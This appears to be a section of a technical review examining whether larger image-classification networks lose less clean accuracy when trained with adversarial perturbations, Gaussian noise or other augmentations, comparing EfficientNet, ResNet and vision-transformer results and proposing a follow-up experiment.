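Larger networks usually make fewer errors to begin with, which complicates comparisons in percentage points. An alternative is to measure the loss relative to the errors that the plain network already makes:

relative cost = clean-accuracy cost / (100% − clean accuracy without the augmentation)

A one-point loss in accuracy raises errors by 4% for a network with 75% accuracy (from 25 to 26 per hundred images), but by 20% for a network with 95% accuracy (from 5 to 6). If an augmentation raises every network's errors by 10%, the loss in points shrinks as baseline accuracy improves, even though larger networks handle the augmentation no better.

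### EfficientNets trained on adversarial images

The most detailed results by model size come from AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images with separate normalization layers. Xie and colleagues tested it on eight EfficientNets, from the smallest, B0, to the largest, B7, and compared it with training on the same mixture with shared normalization layers. Each pixel value in an adversarial image could differ from the original by up to 4/255.

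| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | B0 | B5 | B6 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 77.3% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Both kinds, shared layers | 76.2% | about 83.8% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Both kinds, separate layers | 77.1% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| The same network, tested with its auxiliary layers | 73.7% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.3% |

With shared layers, adversarial images lowered B0's clean accuracy by 1.1 points but raised B7's by 0.6. This reversal is the best evidence in this experiment that larger networks avoid the loss. The advantage of separate layers over shared ones also fell, from 0.9 points for B0 to 0.1 for B7.

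Xie and colleagues suggest that more powerful networks are better at learning a unified internal representation of both kinds of image. They cite the gap in clean accuracy between the main and auxiliary layers, which fell from 3.4 points in B0 to 1.9 in B7. This differs slightly from the capacity argument, because a network with a unified representation uses the same features for both kinds of image, so separate rules are less necessary.

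The fall in the difference from 3.4 points for B0 to 1.9 for B7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from B7 making fewer errors overall. As a share of the main layers' errors, the difference is 15% for B0, 18% for B3 and 13% for B7. If B7 had B0's ratio, its difference would be 2.2 points. Fewer errors overall can't explain why the difference changes sign with shared layers.

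Network size also affected which attack strength gave the best accuracy. With separate layers, B0 reached 77.6% when the attack could change pixel values by only 1/255, half a point more than with the 4/255 attack. B7 reached 85.2% with the stronger attack and 85.0% with the weaker one. The differences for the large networks are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is fairly regular, since B0, B1 and B2 all did best with the weakest attack and B6 and B7 with the strongest.

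Some of the conflict remained even in B7. When Xie and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 6/255, its clean accuracy rose to 85.3% with separate layers but fell to 85.0% with shared ones. A larger network may therefore only change how large a perturbation must be before it does harm.

Larger EfficientNets have more weights, but they also process larger input images, so B7 receives more detail than B0. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of weights.

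### Deeper ResNets

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on four ResNets, with the 4/255 attack:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, clean images only | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Loss with shared layers (points) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| The same loss relative to existing errors | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Gain with separate layers (points) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

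The ResNets' loss more than halved between 50 and 200 layers and also halved relative to existing errors, which supports the capacity argument. However, the loss never became a gain, and separate layers were still 2.2 points better than shared ones at 200 layers.

The loss in clean accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of weights. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million weights and lost 1.1 points, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million and lost 3.2 under the same attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that architecture plays an important role. The training also differed, because the EfficientNets used AutoAugment, whose varied images may have left less for the adversarial images to disrupt.

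### Whether adversarial results carry over to noise

These experiments all used adversarial perturbations, and random noise may not behave the same way. An attack depends on the network, so the same limit of 4/255 produces different images for B0 and B7, while random noise of a given strength is the same for both. Strong noise is also easier to detect than these perturbations.

In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) compared random and adversarial image changes on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. They trained it on ImageNet with RandAugment and one of the two kinds of change, using both the original and the changed images. The network had no separate normalization layers for original and changed images, but each changed image used the same dropout pattern as its original, so both trained the same part of the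 network.

| Added to RandAugment | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.92% | 52.46 |
| Random pixel changes | 79.72% | 52.83 |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 80.42% | 47.68 |
| Random changes at several scales | 80.06% | 52.49 |
| Adversarial changes at several scales | 81.71% | 44.99 |

The multi-scale version changes squares of 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 pixels as well as single pixels. The largest squares can become brighter or darker by almost half the full range, while single pixels change very little. Herrmann and colleagues reason that structured changes can be large without making the object unrecognizable, much like a change in brightness.

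Adversarial pixel changes raised clean accuracy by 0.50 points, while random ones lowered it by 0.20. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the random changes did not improve robustness. If they stayed within the attack's limit of 4/255 per pixel value, they were far weaker than the noise in most noise-training experiments, which would explain why they had so little effect.

A gain from adversarial examples therefore does not imply a gain from random noise, at least at such low strengths. AdvProp's results show that a larger network can train on two conflicting kinds of image without losing clean accuracy, but they do not show how large a network would need to be to do the same with Gaussian noise or stylization.

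### Gaussian noise on larger networks

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for random noise. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, choosing the noise strength separately for each, and settled on a maximum σ of 0.1 for all four. They also tested ResNet-200 with a maximum of 0.2.

| Network and dataset | Plain | With noise | Loss (points) | Relative to existing errors |
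|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.1 | 55% |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 94.6% | 2.2 | 69% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4% | 75.6% | 0.8 | 3% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6% | 78.7% | −0.1 | −0.5% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet, maximum σ of 0.2 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 0.5 | 2% |

On ImageNet, noise of the same strength lowered clean accuracy in the shallower network but not in the deeper one. The 0.9-point difference between the two losses is probably real, since chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.2 points.

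ResNet-200 kept its clean accuracy and still learned from the noisy images. Noise training lowered its mCE, measured relative to the plain ResNet-50, from 0.881 to 0.795, almost as large an improvement as the ResNet-50's fall from 1.000 to 0.898. But it also made ResNet-200 worse at some other corruptions, and the increase in error was larger than for ResNet-50. On the released ImageNet-C files, corruption error on contrast changes rose from 0.658 to 0.699 for ResNet-200 and from 0.748 to 0.754 for ResNet-50. Fog showed the same pattern.

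Doubling the maximum σ brought back a loss of 0.5 points in clean accuracy. As with adversarial images, extra depth seems to let a network train on stronger augmentation without losing clean accuracy, but not to prevent the loss at every strength.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the capacity argument much less well. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues describe Shake-Shake as the higher-capacity network, yet it lost slightly more clean accuracy than the WideResNet and gained less robustness, with an mCE of 0.977 against 0.887. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two networks also differ in architecture and Shake-Shake trained for 600 epochs instead of 200. But both are very large for a dataset of 50,000 small images, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the lost accuracy. A shortage of training images is a more plausible explanation.

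### Larger networks that overfit the noise

Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, found the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts. Avrutskiy trained fully connected networks of four sizes to find the corners of a cube from a 41 × 41 pixel picture. The networks trained on 97,020 pictures, either clean or with random Gaussian noise at a fixed σ of 0.055. The errors below are typical for the corners' coordinates, as a share of how much those coordinates vary.

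| Weights in the network | 0.6 million | 1.5 million | 4 million | 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, new clean pictures | 1.04% | 0.60% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| Noise training, new clean pictures | 2.17% | 1.93% | 2.47% | 3.98% |
| Noise training, clean versions of the training pictures | 1.87% | 1.61% | 1.65% | 2.31% |

The harm from noise grew with network size, from 1.1 percentage points of added error in the smallest network to 3.5 in the largest. The error on noisy training pictures fell slowly as the networks grew. Avrutskiy concludes that the larger networks overfitted to that particular amount of noise. The last row supports this, because the largest network did poorly even on clean versions of pictures it had trained on.

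Geometry probably explains much of this. Each picture has 1,681 pixel values, so the distance between a noisy picture and its original is about 0.055 × √1681 = 2.26, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04. The noisy pictures therefore form a thin shell around each original, and the network never trains on anything near the clean picture at the centre. A flexible network can fit the shell closely and still give almost any output on the clean picture.

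A network benefits from being able to tell noisy images from clean ones only if it trains on both. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues drew the noise level σ uniformly from a range starting at zero, so their networks saw some nearly clean images. This may be one reason ResNet-200 did not lose accuracy. Mixing clean and noisy images in each batch also avoids the problem of training only on noisy ones.

Avrutskiy also trained networks of the same sizes to match how the answer should change when the picture changes slightly, rather than to give the same answer for every noisy copy. The error on clean pictures fell from 9.95% for the smallest network to 2.24% for the largest, so extra weights helped when the training target was better matched to the task.

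This result may not apply directly to image classifiers. The networks were not convolutional, and they had to estimate a coordinate exactly, whereas a classifier only has to rank the right class first. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to any general claim that more weights make noise training harmless.

### Underfitting and the best augmentation strength

Very small networks cannot fit even ordinary training images well. In *Network Augmentation for Tiny Deep Learning*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2021) found that AutoAugment and Mixup improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet but lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2-Tiny. They describe MobileNetV2-Tiny as 174 times smaller, which matches the difference in computation, but it has only about 34 times fewer weights (0.75 million against 25.5 million).

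To test their explanation, Cai and colleagues made training easier for the small network. They embedded it in a wider network that shared its weights, and trained it both alone and as part of the larger one:

loss = L(small network) + α · L(small network with extra width)

At test time they kept only the small network. The method raised MobileNetV2-Tiny's accuracy from 51.7% to 53.3% but lowered ResNet-50's from 76.8% to 76.5%. This supports the view that tiny networks underfit. If they do, an augmentation that makes images harder would lower their accuracy even without a conflict between clean and altered images.

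In networks large enough to overfit, the best augmentation strength rises with network size. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) trained WideResNets of seven widths on CIFAR-10 with different distortion strengths, averaging 20 runs per setting. Wider networks reached their highest clean accuracy at stronger distortions. This matches what Xie and colleagues saw with adversarial attacks instead of random alterations.

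The best augmentation strength also rose with the number of training images, which is surprising if augmentation mainly substitutes for missing data. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion leaves too little signal in a small dataset. This is another reason to consider the number of weights separately from the amount of data.

In the same study, how much the gain from augmentation shrank in a larger model depended on the measure. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-2 by 2.9 points and that of the much wider WideResNet-28-10 by only 2.1, but it removed similar shares of their errors, about 12% and 11% respectively.

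### Transformers and larger datasets

In *How to train your ViT?* (2021), Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues varied model size, data and computation within one family of networks. Their plain vision transformers ranged from ViT-Ti, with 5.8 million weights, to ViT-L, with 307 million. They trained each model at seven levels of augmentation, from only crops and flips to strong RandAugment and Mixup, with and without dropout and a related regularizer. The datasets were the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, about ten times larger.

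| Training | Effect of augmentation and regularization |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, 300 epochs | Helped at every model size |
| ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | Lowered accuracy for all but the largest models |
| ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs | Helped more models, but still harmed the smaller ones |

Thirty epochs on ImageNet-21k take about as much computation as 300 on ImageNet, so with computation held constant, ten times more data turned a gain into a loss for most models. This is expected if the gain comes from preventing memorization, because a network that sees each picture only 30 times has less chance to memorize it. The largest models can still memorize the pictures, so they still benefit.

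More data can also make augmentation more favourable. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less as the number of training images grew. The two findings are compatible if extra images reduce both the harm from augmentation, by helping the network learn the right response to perturbed inputs, and the benefit, by leaving less overfitting to prevent. For mild alterations such as RandAugment, the loss of benefit may outweigh the reduction in harm.

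Large models usually train on large datasets, so these effects can partly cancel out as models grow. A bigger transformer trained on proportionally more images might gain no more from augmentation than a small one does today.

Size is not the only difference between architectures either, as Umakantha and colleagues showed with their similarly sized ResNet-50 and ViT-Small.

### Pretrained models

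Pretraining provides features that already work on clean images, so there is less overfitting for augmentation to prevent. When Steiner and colleagues transferred pretrained transformers to small datasets of pets and satellite images, additional augmentation and regularization did not help. In a related setting, Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k and found that adversarial pixel changes still raised its ImageNet accuracy, from 84.42% to 84.82%.

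Recent work on noise and blur rarely varies model size. Wiemann and colleagues tested alternating noise on only one pretrained ResNet and one pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also uses only ViT-B/16. Despite the title, its training images have ordinary Gaussian blur or noise rather than adversarial perturbations. Accuracy on new blurred images rose steadily with the strength of the blur in training, but this result doesn't show how accuracy on sharp images changed.

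*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) comes closer to answering this, with results for both ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base under Gaussian noise at three strengths. It attributes ViT-Tiny's low accuracy to underfitting, but it compares accuracy under noise rather than the loss of accuracy on clean images. For stylization, Siedel and colleagues used WideResNet-28-4 as their main model.

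No study appears to have measured the clean-accuracy cost of fixed noise or stylization across a full range of transformer or pretrained-model sizes. Such an experiment would be straightforward, if expensive:

1. Take one family, such as ViT-Ti to ViT-L, and keep the input size the same for every model.
2. Train each model with and without the augmentation, using the same strength, share of clean images and number of updates. Repeat this for noise and for stylization.
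3. Run every setting on a tenth of the dataset and on all of it, from random weights and from pretrained ones.
4. Report clean accuracy in points and relative to existing errors, along with accuracy on corrupted images, so that a model that learned nothing from the augmentation does not count as a success.

The accuracy losses to be measured are often below half a point, so each setting would need several seeds. With five seeds per setting and seed variation like a ResNet-50's, each measured loss would have a standard error of about 0.06 points.

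The experiment should also include a run with enough images that none is repeated during training. The models could then memorize very little, so augmentation would have little overfitting to prevent. If the loss of clean accuracy still shrank with model size, larger models would have to be better at reconciling clean and augmented images. If it stayed the same, the apparent advantage of larger models in existing results would mostly come from regularization.
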